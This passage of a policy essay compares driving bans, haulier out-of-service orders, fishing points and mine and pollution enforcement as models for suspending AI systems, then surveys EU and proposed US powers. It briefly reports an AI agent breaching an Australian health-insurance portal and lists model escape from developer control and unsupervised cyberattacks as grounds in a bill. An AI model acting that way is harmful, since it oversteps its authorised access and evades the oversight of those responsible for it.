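Many suspended drivers have done nothing dangerous on the road. Carnegie and Eger found that every US state suspends licences for at least some reasons unrelated to driving. Of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, 47 did so for unpaid child support, 15 for truancy and 14 for stealing fuel. Oregon suspended the licences of minors who tried to buy tobacco. In the six states they studied, 27% of suspended drivers in 2002 and 36% in 2006 had been suspended for non-driving reasons.

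Gebers and DeYoung (2002), in *An Examination of the Characteristics and Traffic Risk of Drivers Suspended/Revoked*, compared the records of Californians who lost their licences for different reasons. The table gives some of their results for the three years before suspension.

| Reason for losing the licence | Crash rate before the ban (licensed drivers = 1) |
|---|---|
| No proof of insurance after a crash | 7.58 |
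| Too many points | 5.49 |
| Serious offence, such as reckless driving | 3.58 |
| Letting required insurance lapse | 3.14 |
| Drink- or drug-driving | 2.11 |
| Missing a court date or not paying a fine | 1.89 |
| Unpaid child support | 1.32 |

Parents who owed child support were about as likely to crash as licensed men under 25, whose figure was 1.33. The two highest figures partly result from the rules. Everyone in the first group had crashed, because the state discovered their missing insurance through the crash, and at-fault crashes also add points. Gebers and DeYoung therefore warn against using these figures to predict how the drivers will behave later.

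Carnegie and Eger found that the difference remained after the suspension. Drivers suspended for bad driving were about twice as likely as those suspended for other reasons to have a later moving violation (29% against 15%) and almost four times as likely to have a recorded crash (3.4% against 0.9%). Their paper gives the last figure as 0.09%, but 218 drivers out of 24,248 is 0.9%. The real difference between dangerous and harmless drivers may be larger, because Carnegie and Eger counted people who hadn't paid a traffic fine as suspended for bad driving.

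Banning someone who was no great danger prevents few crashes, and it may also weaken the ban for everyone else. Gebers and DeYoung point out that the authorities already catch and convict few of the people who drive while suspended, and argue that adding more offences that lead to suspension threatens the whole system. If the police could catch 50,000 suspended drivers a year out of a million, each driver would have a 5% chance of getting caught. If the state then suspended another 500,000 people over debts and they drove as often as the rest, the chance would fall to 3.3% for everyone, including reckless drivers. Officers also have less reason to pursue a suspended driver if he may only owe child support.

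People who lose a licence over money they owe often need to drive to earn a living, so they have a strong reason to ignore the ban. As more of them drive illegally without consequences, more of their friends and relatives will see that it can be done. An AI regulator that suspended systems over late paperwork could similarly teach developers to treat suspension as a nuisance.

Carnegie and Eger suggest giving these drivers a "restricted" status that still allows them to drive to work, training and medical appointments. Gebers and DeYoung propose ending licence suspensions for non-driving offences. Both proposals would let the police concentrate on dangerous drivers, but the first keeps some of the pressure to pay.

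### Passing the points to someone else

Under a points system, it can be easier to avoid a ban than to drive while banned. A speed camera identifies a car, so the authorities usually write to its owner, who can name another person as the driver. Owners need this option because people lend their cars, but it also allows them to name someone who wasn't driving.

In New South Wales, some people offer online to take other drivers' demerit points for a fee, which is a crime. The state government set up a taskforce after a French national's licence reached more than 200 demerit points. According to the NSW Government's *Demerit point scheme put under the spotlight by Taskforce*, the taskforce is investigating false nominations and offers to take points for money, including those on Facebook Marketplace.

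Such a market exists because a point costs some drivers much more than others. In the earlier example, where a driver loses a licence worth 300 units at three points, one more point costs a driver with two points 240 units and a driver with none 9.6. If they ignore the risk of prosecution, both gain when the first pays the second any amount between those figures to take the point. The rising cost of each point is supposed to make drivers near the limit careful, but it also makes them willing to pay the most to pass a point on. If they can do that for 20 or 30 units, the threat of losing the licence becomes little more than an extra fine.

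Bourgeon and Picard's model requires that driving records distinguish reckless drivers from normal ones, and trading points also makes this harder. After a sale, the reckless driver's record looks clean because the points are on a harmless person's record. Someone with 200 points might be an extremely dangerous driver or might hardly drive at all. The taskforce is also considering what to do about people who own a vehicle and receive its penalties but don't drive it.

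The state's penalties give sellers little reason to stop. A driver with 20 or more points gets the same five-month suspension as a driver with 13, so once someone has reached the limit, further points don't lengthen the suspension. A driver may also lose the licence over unpaid fines, get it back, and then drive legally until the suspension for excess points begins.

This kind of abuse seems to be rare, or at least rarely results in a very high points total. The taskforce is focusing on drivers with 20 or more points, who are 0.005% of the state's 6.9 million licence holders, or about 350 people. That group would exclude a buyer with a clean record and a seller who takes three points for one friend.

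Drivers can also use foreign licences to get round a ban. A state can record a visitor's offences, but it may not know about earlier ones, and it can't take away a licence that another country issued. New South Wales now gives people on foreign licences no more than six months to convert to a local one.

Most US states belong to the Driver License Compact, which is meant to give each driver one licence and one record. States report convictions to the driver's home state, which can treat them as if the offences had happened there. In practice, the sharing is incomplete. Parrish couldn't determine whether drivers with out-of-state licences at the Sacramento checkpoints were suspended, because California's database doesn't contain their records. In 2025 the European Union adopted a directive under which serious driving bans in one member state will apply in the others, but governments have several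 years to put it into effect. Agreements like these stop a banned driver from getting another licence, but not from driving without one.

### Thresholds that courts don't enforce

In Britain, a driver who reaches 12 points within three years normally faces a six-month ban, but can try to avoid it by arguing in court that it would cause exceptional hardship, such as losing a job. *More than 4,000 drivers with 12 or more speeding points* (2026), by the motoring company RAC, reports that 4,154 people with at least 12 points for speeding alone were still allowed to drive in March 2026, according to figures from the national licensing agency. Of these, 117 had 20 or more points, including one with 43 and another with 45. The RAC's *Welsh driver with over 200 penalty points* describes an earlier case in which the driver still held a valid licence.

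The count excludes people who reached 12 points partly through other offences, such as using a phone, so the total over the threshold is probably higher. But some of the 4,154 may still have been waiting for a court hearing.

How much this weakens deterrence depends on what share of drivers escape a ban when they reach 12 points, which the RAC's figures don't show. If courts spare one in 20, the threat weakens by only 5%, but if they spare half, it weakens by half. The effect may also be strongest among people who can most easily show hardship, such as those who drive for a living and so are on the road the most.

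A court may have good reason to spare a driver, since a ban may harm a carer's patients or a small firm's employees more than it harms the driver. A regulator faces the same problem with an AI system that hospitals rely on.

The RAC supports giving courts the further option of ordering a device that prevents the car from exceeding the speed limit except in an emergency. The driver could then keep working. Since the order would do much less damage than a ban, courts should be more willing to impose it. It would not prevent other dangerous driving, and the driver could still use a different car.

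### Leaving the scene of a crash

Driving bans can also make crashes worse by giving drivers a reason to flee. San Bernardino's *Traffic Safety Facts*, a Californian fact sheet that summarises other research, reports that disqualified drivers are involved in hit-and-run crashes at nearly 20 times the rate of the general population, and in drink-driving crashes at nearly six times the rate. Across the United States, roughly half of the drivers who leave the scene of a fatal crash may have no valid licence. That estimate is imprecise because researchers had to fill in missing details for nearly half of the drivers who fled, many of whom the police never identified.

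These figures don't prove that bans cause people to flee, because many suspended drivers lost their licence for drinking, and drunk drivers have their own reason to leave before the police arrive. But a ban clearly gives drivers another reason to flee. A licensed, sober driver who stops after a minor collision may face only an insurance claim, while a suspended driver in California faces a criminal charge and the loss of the car.

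A harsher penalty for driving while suspended should persuade more people not to drive, as New Jersey's law may have done. But it also gives those who drive anyway and crash a stronger reason to leave an injured person in the road. Harsher penalties can likewise give AI developers a stronger reason to hide incidents.

### Taking the car as well as the licence

Another suspension is unlikely to deter someone who has already ignored several. ABC News' *Beware of Unlicensed Drivers* reports on a study of US fatal crashes from 1993 to 1997, which found that 28% of the drivers without a valid licence had received at least three suspensions or revocations in the previous three years. Many governments have therefore begun to take action against the driver's car.

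From January 1995, California allowed police to seize the car of anyone caught driving while suspended or unlicensed and keep it for 30 days. DeYoung compared 6,327 drivers who lost their cars with 6,397 similar drivers caught in 1994, and followed each driver for a year.

| Change after impoundment | First offenders | Repeat offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Convictions for driving while suspended or unlicensed | −23.8% | −34.2% |
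| All traffic convictions | −18.1% | −22.3% |
| Crashes | −24.7% | −37.6% |

Thirty days is only 8% of a year, so losing the car for that long can't by itself explain reductions of this size. Either the experience made drivers more wary of breaking the ban (specific deterrence), or many of them went without a car for much longer (incapacitation), perhaps because they couldn't afford the fees to get it back. Encouragingly, the reductions were larger among repeat offenders, whom other penalties had failed to change.

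The estimates are probably too high, though. DeYoung adjusted for differences between the two groups but couldn't assign drivers to them at random, and one group was caught in 1994 and the other in 1995. *An Evaluation of the General Deterrent Effect of Vehicle Impoundment* (DeYoung, 2000) shows that the crash rate of all suspended drivers in California was already falling strongly during this period, so the 1995 group would have crashed less than the 1994 group even without the new law.

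The later study tested whether the threat of losing a car also deterred suspended drivers who hadn't been caught. Their crash rate fell by 13.6% when the law took effect, but the rate for drivers with valid licences, who weren't subject to the threat, fell by 8.3% at the same time. Once DeYoung allowed for this, the remaining effect was only marginally significant, and it soon disappeared. Many suspended drivers may never have heard of the law, and others may have known that the police rarely stop anyone.

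Studies elsewhere found similar results for drivers who actually lost the use of their cars. DeYoung cites one from Portland, Oregon, where seizing cars cut reoffending by about half, and two from Ohio. One Ohio county towed cars away, while another returned them to the owner's home and locked the steering wheel. Both methods reduced reoffending while the car was out of use and after the owner got it back. *DWI and Vehicle Action Programs*, a State of Oregon review of such measures, describes their link with fewer crashes and convictions as credible because several large studies found it.

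Canadian data are less favourable. Three provinces added vehicle impoundment to the short suspensions they gave drivers with moderate amounts of alcohol in their blood (Smith, Brubacher and colleagues, 2019, *Does the inclusion of vehicle impoundment in provincial short-term administrative driver's license*). Alcohol-related fatal crashes fell by 47% in British Columbia and 38% in Alberta, where the decline had begun before the change, but hardly changed in Saskatchewan. They also fell by 36% in Ontario and 35% in Manitoba, which had short suspensions but had not added impoundment.

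Smith and colleagues conclude that impoundment alone has a limited effect on fatal crashes. This is consistent with the Californian results for individual offenders, because province-wide crash totals mostly reflect people who never had a car impounded. In both places, the evidence that impoundment deters the wider public is weak.

Confiscating a car's number plates or cancelling its registration is cheaper than storing the car, and it lets police spot a violation without stopping anyone. But the owner still has a working car. The Oregon review notes that most states' motor vehicle departments had to rely on local police to find cars with suspended registrations, so this measure has the same weakness as the driving ban it is supposed to support.

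An alcohol interlock stops a car from starting if it detects too much alcohol on the driver's breath. Unlike a ban, it lets the driver keep driving to work, but it prevents them from driving that car drunk. Studies generally find that drink-driving arrests fall while the device is fitted and rise again after it is removed, so it seems to work by incapacitation, with little lasting change in habits.

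Getting people to install an interlock is the harder problem. Roth and colleagues report that most offenders whom courts could require to fit one never did so. Installation was expensive, some offenders claimed not to own a car, and courts found compliance laborious to monitor. Driving illegally without the device was also cheap and fairly unlikely to be detected. Some states made matters worse by requiring repeat offenders to stop driving entirely for a period before they could have an interlock, during which they might learn that nobody was checking. Minnesota, New Mexico and Washington have shortened or removed that period for people who install the device.

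Measures that act on the car therefore seem to work better than a ban on the person. A locked steering wheel stops the owner from driving that car whether or not they respect the law. But these measures only affect people the police have already caught, and those people can still borrow a relative's car or buy an old one, much as a company that loses its licence can reopen under a new name.

The evidence for this pattern is indirect, because the car measures were added to a suspension and nobody tested them against one. A fair test would randomly assign drivers caught for the same offence to a ban alone or to a ban with an immobilised car, then measure how often each group drove, in any vehicle, during the ban and for a year afterwards. If the second group switched cars, most of the apparent advantage of immobilising them would disappear. An equivalent test would be harder for an AI measure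 to pass, because copying a model costs far less than buying another car.

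## Companies that can lose an operating licence

AI developers are companies, and a company can get round a ban in a way that a driver can't, by closing, passing its vehicles and staff to a new company, and applying for a fresh licence. In American road haulage this is cheap and fairly easy. EU fishing law tries to prevent it by attaching penalty points to the boat. Factories and mines can't easily escape regulators this way, so the problem for American regulators of air pollution and mine safety is whether they use escalating penalties often enough for anyone to fear them.

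### Hauliers that close and reopen

Firms that carry goods or passengers between US states must register with the Department of Transportation and receive a number under which the government collects their safety records. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), an agency of the department, can order a firm *out of service*, meaning it must stop operating. FMCSA can issue an order for an unfit safety rating, an imminent hazard or a fine left unpaid for 90 days. From roughly 2010 to 2012, it counted about 4,800 orders for unpaid fines, compared with about 2,800 for unfit ratings and 63 for imminent hazards.

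A *chameleon carrier* is a firm that registers under a new identity to escape an order, a fine or a bad record. In August 2008 a bus crashed in Sherman, Texas, killing 17 passengers. Federal investigators found that its operator was a chameleon that FMCSA had ordered out of service two months earlier. At the time, an owner could apply online with the same business name, address and phone number as before, and FMCSA had no process for detecting the match.

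The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO (2009) identified 20 bus companies that were probably reincarnations of banned ones. One in California had the banned company's brochures and business cards on its shop counter. FMCSA had closed the original company over an unpaid fine of about $5,000 for 11 safety violations. It closed the new company in June 2009, also over an unpaid fine.

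For GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012), the auditors searched for chameleons among all of the roughly 326,000 firms that applied to register from 2005 to 2010. They compared each applicant with every firm that had registered since 1974 and gave each pair a score:

score = (company name × officer's name) + 2 × social security number + 2 × employer tax number + 2 × business location number + phone + 0.5 × address

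Each item counted as 1 if the two firms matched on it and 0 if they didn't. The company name and the officer's name together counted as one item, and both had to match, because many unrelated firms share one or the other. GAO set the threshold at 1.5, so a shared phone number wasn't enough, but a shared phone number, company name and officer (a score of 2) was. The older firm also needed a motive to hide, which meant a severe crash, a fine, an out-of-service or hazard order, a failed safety rating or a bankruptcy before the new firm applied.

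This test flagged 1,136 applicants in 2010 as possible chameleons, up from 759 in 2005. Most of the increase came from growth in applications, since the share of applicants flagged rose only from 1.5% to 1.7%.

A match doesn't prove evasion, because owners also set up new companies after a divorce or a move. GAO therefore checked whether firms with a motive to evade were more likely to reappear. They were 2.6 times as likely as other old firms to match an applicant in 2009, and 2.2 times as likely in 2010. If innocent matches are equally common in both groups, somewhat more than half of the suspected cases were real evasion. The true share could be lower, because a bankrupt haulier may start again for honest reasons. But the method also misses owners who change every detail, and those who change identity before FMCSA has recorded anything against them.

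GAO found that 18% of the suspected chameleons later had a crash that killed or injured someone, compared with 6% of other new applicants. This gap probably exaggerates how much more dangerously the suspected chameleons drove. GAO included applicants that never operated, and thousands of new firms leave the industry soon after applying. If all of the suspected chameleons but only half of the other applicants ever operated, the rates among active firms would be 18% and 12%. GAO also didn't adjust for the number of trucks or miles driven. The data firm Fusable has since put the ratio at four to one, according to *Lawmakers attempt to show chameleon carriers' true colors*, from the Office of Congresswoman Harriet Hageman.

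Despite their crashes, the suspected chameleons were less likely than other new firms to receive an out-of-service order (7% against 11%). Perhaps experienced owners know how to pass the safety audit that every new firm faces.

### Checking firms at the door

After the Sherman crash, FMCSA began vetting every application from bus companies, and from 2009 it also vetted those from household movers. By May 2011 it had vetted 5,777 applications and rejected 1,408, though not always because the applicant was a chameleon. Another 594 applicants withdrew. A further 527 switched their applications from household moving to freight haulage, which FMCSA didn't vet, and officials suspected that some did so to avoid the check. Freight firms made up 94% of the suspected chameleons that GAO found.

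FMCSA built a screening method based on GAO's and extended vetting to all new applicants in February 2016, as GAO later confirmed. It is unclear how well this worked. FreightWaves' *FMCSA Delivers on 30-Year Promise With Motus Registration System* reports that the ARCHI screening tool flagged about 8,000 of 90,000 applicants (9%) between 2012 and 2016. This was five times the share GAO had found, so either chameleons had become much more common or the tool wrongly flagged many applicants.

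Ten years after vetting became universal, the government still described registration as easy to cheat. Until May 2026 an applicant needed only an email address, a name and a physical address, according to the Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Launches New Anti-Fraud Registration System* (2026). The new system, Motus, requires a government identity document and a face scan. These checks should stop people from inventing an applicant, but they alone can't stop a banned owner from asking a relative to apply.

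### Proving that the new firm is the old one

FMCSA finds it much easier to reject a suspected chameleon than to close one later. Bus companies, movers and other hauliers for hire must satisfy the agency before they can start, but once they have permission, the agency has to prove the link to the old firm to close them.

The law makes this hard because a company that buys another's assets does not normally take on its liabilities. The rule protects honest buyers. A haulier that buys ten used trucks from a failed competitor shouldn't inherit the competitor's fines. Most US states recognise four exceptions: the buyer agreed to take on the liabilities, the two firms in effect merged, the new firm is a "mere continuation" of the old one, or the owners made the sale to escape liability. FMCSA usually relies on the "mere continuation" exception.

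Some states apply that exception narrowly. Florida requires both firms to have the same officers, directors and shareholders, so an owner can avoid it by naming a spouse as the new company's officer. In New York, FMCSA has difficulty using the exception if the two firms operated at the same time, even briefly. Texas holds the buyer liable only if the buyer expressly accepted the liabilities, and officials said they could hardly win a case there unless the firm confessed.

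A federal test called *substantial continuity* is based on the business rather than its legal owners. The factors are whether the new firm has the same employees, managers, premises, products, name, assets and operations as the old one, and whether it presents itself to the public as the old firm. Not every factor has to be present. In 2010, an FMCSA decision left it unclear whether the agency should apply this test or state law. Staff began collecting evidence for both, and cases in the southern office that had taken three to six weeks took six to twelve months.

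The penalties were also small. A first offence of evading the regulations carried a fine of $200 to $500, and applying for permission to operate cost $300. A firm that owed a $5,000 fine could pay it, or apply again under a new identity for $300 and risk having to pay the old fine plus another $500. On average, the new identity would be cheaper unless the chance of getting caught was above about 85%. This leaves out the cost of new insurance and lost customers, but four-fifths of carriers have six vehicles or fewer, and many have little reputation to lose.

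Raising the original fines would make the problem worse, because a firm that owes more has more to gain from closing and re-registering under a new name. GAO warned that very high fines could encourage firms to become chameleons in this way. Regulators would also have to raise the penalty for evasion or the chance of detecting it.

Congress has since considered tougher rules. A bill introduced in February 2026, the *Safety and Accountability in Freight Enforcement Act* (2026), would require FMCSA to build a tool that checks for shared owners, managers, vehicles, drivers, insurance and premises, and for suspicious opening and closing dates. An official would make the final decision, and a rejected applicant would be told which factors the tool had flagged and have 30 days to correct the application. Under the bill, GAO would also produce a new count. Senators introduced a companion bill in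 July (Transport Topics' *Senators introduce SAFE Act to target chameleon carriers*). Another proposal, made in September, would let the transportation secretary deactivate certain registration numbers immediately (FleetOwner's *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules* (2026)).

GAO's evidence is about evasion and doesn't show whether the threat of an out-of-service order makes hauliers safer. A large company with a well-known name and hundreds of trucks has much more to lose from an order and would find it harder to evade one. The threat may therefore work well on such companies even if thousands of small ones ignore it.

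### Fishing boats that keep their points

EU countries record points against a fishing vessel's licence for serious infringements, such as fishing in a closed area or using illegal nets. The EU's 2011 rules set three to seven points for each infringement and suspended the licence at 18 points. The first suspension lasts at least two months. Later ones last at least four months at 36 points, eight at 54 and twelve at 72, and the owner loses the licence permanently at 90. Three years without a serious infringement clear the record, according to the European Commission's *Infringements and sanctions*.

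Points stay with the vessel when the owner sells it. Otherwise, an owner close to a suspension could transfer the boat to a relative's company and start again at zero, as some American hauliers do. The points also reduce the boat's price. If a boat earns €20,000 of profit a month and a buyer thinks its points raise the chance of a two-month suspension by 30 percentage points, the buyer should offer about €12,000 less. An owner who sells up and leaves the industry therefore still pays for past infringements, provided that the buyer can see the record before the sale.

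The rule can be hard on a buyer who didn't check a boat's record. An owner with several boats could use the one with the cleanest record for the riskiest trips, but EU law partly closes this gap by also requiring countries to record points against the captain. Points can follow a boat because, unlike an AI model, it is a large, registered object that can't be in two places at once.

In 2017 the European Court of Auditors, which checks how EU policies and spending work, concluded that the EU's fisheries controls were not yet effective enough. Some countries had not fully introduced the points system, and the auditors found repeat offenders in every country they examined, according to *More must be done to catch and punish fisheries law breakers*, a statement by the environmental law charity ClientEarth. The repeat offenders alone don't show that the points fail to deter, since some people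 reoffend even when a penalty works, as the German speeders showed. The failure to fully introduce the points is a more serious problem, because a fisherman has no reason to fear a suspension that his country never imposes.

Five years later, the European Court of Auditors (2022) found that the authorities punished most of the serious infringements they detected, and on time. But the average fine for a similar infringement ranged from about €200 in Cyprus, Lithuania and Estonia to more than €7,000 in Spain. In some countries, penalties were too small to deter illegal fishing, given the profit it brought. The auditors recommended that countries apply the points consistently.

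National governments have a reason to be lenient with their own fishing boats. If a country suspends one, its port loses the income, while fishermen from every country that shares the stock benefit from the fish left in the sea. The European Commission can take governments to court over weak enforcement. It began 11 legal procedures against eight countries between 2015 and 2021, some of them over penalties (Agence Europe's *EU Court of Auditors calls on EU countries to do more*). A government whose economy depends on one AI developer would have a similar reason to be lenient, and most countries have no equivalent of the Commission to take them to court.

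None of these audits measured whether boats with 15 points fish more carefully than boats with none. Governments hold the records a researcher would need to apply the Quebec studies' methods to fishing boats, and comparing strict and lenient countries would be especially useful.

### Closer scrutiny of repeat polluters

The best evidence that companies respond to escalating penalties comes from factories and power plants under the US Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) treats a first violation fairly mildly, but a plant that keeps breaking the rules faces much higher fines and can become a "high priority violator", which brings closer scrutiny. This resembles Harrington's model, in which the regulator trusts some firms and strictly supervises others.

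Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated the effect of this escalation. They built a model in which each plant decides when to invest in cleaner equipment, based on its record and the penalties it expects. They needed a model because the EPA applies the escalating system everywhere under the Clean Air Act, so there were no similar plants under flat penalties to compare. From enforcement data, they estimated how much of a burden investment, fines and high priority status are to different plants, then calculated what the same plants would do if penalties no longer depended on their record.

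If the EPA collected the same total in fines through flat penalties instead of escalating ones, damage from pollution would be 164% higher. To keep damage at its present level with flat penalties, the EPA would have to collect 519% more in fines.

A simple example shows why escalation can make such a difference. Suppose a violation usually means that a plant's equipment is failing, and that without a $100,000 repair the plant has a 50% chance of another violation within a year. A $240,000 fine for the second violation makes the repair worthwhile, since the plant would otherwise expect to lose $120,000. If the EPA charges $240,000 for every violation, 20 plants with a first violation pay $4.8 million in total and then make the repair. If the EPA only warns them the first time and threatens a $240,000 fine for the next violation, they make the same repair and pay no fines. Fining the first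 violation doesn't lead to more repairs because the threat of the second fine is enough to prompt them.

Companies fight large fines in court, so a system that needs fewer of them is also easier to run.

The figures of 164% and 519% come from a simulation and depend on the model correctly predicting how plants would behave under an untried system. The direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. The result also concerns fines and scrutiny of plants that kept running throughout. Still, the estimates indicate that high priority status itself burdens most plants, apart from the fines. An AI regulator might therefore get much of the benefit of a threatened ban by publicly placing a developer under closer supervision.

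### Mines with a pattern of violations

US mining law goes further than the Clean Air Act. If a mine's record is bad enough, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) can stop part of its operations for a violation that would otherwise bring only a fine. Congress created this power in the Mine Act of 1977.

The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) sends a mine a written notice when it finds a pattern of violations that could contribute "significantly and substantially" to a hazard. According to the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, if an inspector finds another such violation within 90 days, MSHA may issue a withdrawal order, which requires miners to leave the affected area until the operator fixes the problem. Each later violation of this kind brings another order, until inspectors check the entire mine and find none.

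In theory, this is a strong deterrent. Inspectors must visit every underground mine at least four times a year, so a mine with a notice can expect them to find its next serious violation quickly. Each order stops production immediately, and one clean inspection lifts the threat. In Harrington's model, the chance to have the threat lifted gives a supervised firm its reason to comply.

But MSHA hardly used it. On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Workers had left the mine three times in the preceding months because of ventilation problems. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2010) reported that a computer error had kept the mine off MSHA's list of mines with a potential pattern of violations. Being listed might not have saved the miners, because the first consequence at the time was only a warning letter.

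MSHA called its pattern-of-violations programme "broken" in September 2010. That November it warned 13 mines (ISHN, *MSHA puts 13 mines on notice for potential pattern of violations*, 2010). In December it found that another mine, Maple Eagle No. 1, had also met the criteria for a warning but had under-reported its injuries. Penalties based on reported incidents encourage this kind of concealment. In April 2011 MSHA announced what it described as the first action of its kind under the Mine Act, which Congress had passed 34 years earlier.

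The old procedure made the power easy to avoid. MSHA had to send a preliminary warning, which gave the mine time to improve just enough to avoid a formal notice. MSHA also couldn't count violations that were still under appeal, so an operator could delay a notice by contesting citations, much as Quebec drivers delayed their points by contesting tickets. A rule that took effect in March 2013 removed both obstacles. MSHA now reviews every mine's record at least once a year, and operators can check online how close they are to the criteria. The first review under the new rule led to notices for three mines (ISHN's *MSHA issues first POV notices under new rule* (2013)).

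Before the rule took effect, MSHA predicted that it would prevent 1,796 non-disabling injuries over ten years and bring annual benefits of $12.6 million for costs of $5.9 million. Good evidence on what then happened to injuries is lacking. Simply comparing injuries at the notified mines before and after notice would mislead for the same reasons as with banned drivers: MSHA picks mines at their worst, and its orders reduce their coal production. A better study would compare mines just above and just below the criteria, as Gehrsitz did with drivers, but MSHA has issued only a handful of notices, too few for such a study.

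Three notices among thousands of mines could mean that operators now keep their violations well below the threshold, or equally that the threshold is so high that few of them need to worry. Crediting the threat would require violations and injuries to fall at mines that received no notice, and to fall most at those near the threshold.

### Why the threat was stronger in some industries

| Industry | How often inspectors check | Harm to others from a closure | How easily the firm can start again |
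|---|---|---|---|
| Road haulage | About 15,000 full reviews a year for over 500,000 firms, plus 3.6 million roadside inspections | Usually small, since other hauliers can take the loads | Very easily |
| EU fishing | Varies between countries | Mostly local | Hard with the same boat |
| Factories and power plants | More closely after repeat violations | Large, so fines do most of the work | Hardly at all |
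| Underground mines | At least four times a year | Lost work for miners and their town | Hard at the same site |

Frequent inspection wasn't enough by itself. Inspectors were constantly in American mines and recorded thousands of violations, but for decades a long record of violations didn't lead to closure. FMCSA issued thousands of out-of-service orders, but many small hauliers could escape them for a few hundred dollars. The Clean Air Act's penalties probably worked better because the EPA could impose them without closing anything, and because a power plant can't avoid them by changing its name and moving.

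A large AI developer is more like the power plant than the small haulier. It depends on its brand, its business customers and contracts for large amounts of computing power, and a regulator would notice if the same staff and data centres reappeared under another name. A start-up that adapts someone else's open-weight model and sells access through a website is more like the haulier, because it has few assets to lose and could reopen within days.

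A regulator would therefore be most reluctant to ban large developers and least reluctant to ban start-ups, even though start-ups are more likely to evade a ban. To prevent this, it would have to identify the people behind each application before granting permission, as FMCSA now tries to do, but most AI systems can be deployed without permission.

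## Who can order an AI system out of use, and on what grounds

Developers have reason to fear a suspension only if somebody can order one. Most of them never needed a licence, so there is none to revoke, and the power has to come from another existing law or a new one. Of the European Union, the United States, Britain and Australia, only the EU had a law in force in early December 2026 that was written with the withdrawal of AI systems in mind. The US government had used export controls to force a model offline, and members of Congress had proposed several new powers. Britain and Australia were further from having such a law.

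An incident in June 2026 is a useful test of all these powers. An OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't learn of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

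### Powers already in force

The EU's AI Act contains two powers to order AI out of use. The first, in Article 79, applies to AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that screens job applicants. National market surveillance authorities enforce it, and the European Commission's AI Office has the same powers when one company made both the system and the model underneath. An authority must investigate if it has sufficient reason to think that a system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. If it finds that the system breaks the Act's rules, the company has at most 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall it. If the company does nothing, the authority can ban the system in its own country. Other EU countries and the Commission then have three months to object.

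Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that is up to €1.5 billion.

Oddly, the Act lets the Commission ask for a withdrawal on less evidence than it needs to ask for extra safeguards, though withdrawal is the harsher measure. The Commission can ask for safeguards only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, but it can ask for a withdrawal if it simply finds the step "necessary and appropriate". It would probably talk to the developer first, and it can close a case by making the developer's promises binding.

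Both powers have applied since 2 August 2026. But amendments to the Act have postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. This weakens Article 79 for now, because a national authority has to find that a system breaks a rule, and it has few to cite beyond the Act's bans and transparency duties.

The authorities also need to hear about incidents. Under the Act, an incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. These are all harms that have already happened. If an agent breaks into a power company's network and leaves without touching anything, the company that made the agent may have nothing to report.

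In the United States, the order on Fable 5 was based on export-control law, which sets no public threshold for how dangerous a model must be and leaves courts very little room to review a decision. A June 2026 executive order set up voluntary testing of AI models, so a developer that refuses breaks no rule.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model, which the bill defines by the computing power used to train it. The secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

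The incident must also be one in which the model helps somebody make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

The secretary could first issue a *provisional order* based on a preliminary view of the risk. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, but the secretary could skip this step if the danger was too immediate to wait. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and the secretary couldn't issue another on the same facts. A *final order* would require a written finding with reasons. It would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding.

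Suppose the secretary served a provisional order on 1 March. The developer would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing, at which the Commerce Department would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The department would then have 30 days to decide, and the order would lapse by 15 April unless a final one replaced it. A court could review the order only after it became final, except on constitutional grounds. So a developer could lose a month and a half of sales before any judge looked at the evidence. The order on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under this procedure it would have ended before Anthropic could challenge it in court on non-constitutional grounds.

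A federal court in Washington could overturn a final order, but only if it was "arbitrary, capricious", an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Judges applying that test usually defer to the government on technical questions.

In return, the developer would get much clearer terms than Anthropic got in June. Every order would have to describe the practices that created the risk, state the criteria for lifting the order and, if the developer could fix the problem, explain how. The developer could apply to have the order lifted, and the secretary would have 14 days to answer.

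A developer that defied an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day. The maximum is about three times the daily profit of $3.3 million that the developer in the earlier example earns from its system. But a company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, and might treat $10 million as a cost of staying open. The criminal penalty matters more for such a company, because anyone who wilfully breaks an order or directs somebody else to, including the executives who make the decision, could go to prison for up to ten years.

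The FRONTIER Act would also make this procedure the only way for any part of the US government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That looks like a response to the June order, but an official could perhaps avoid the procedure by giving a different reason, such as a security concern that falls short of catastrophe.

### The other American proposals

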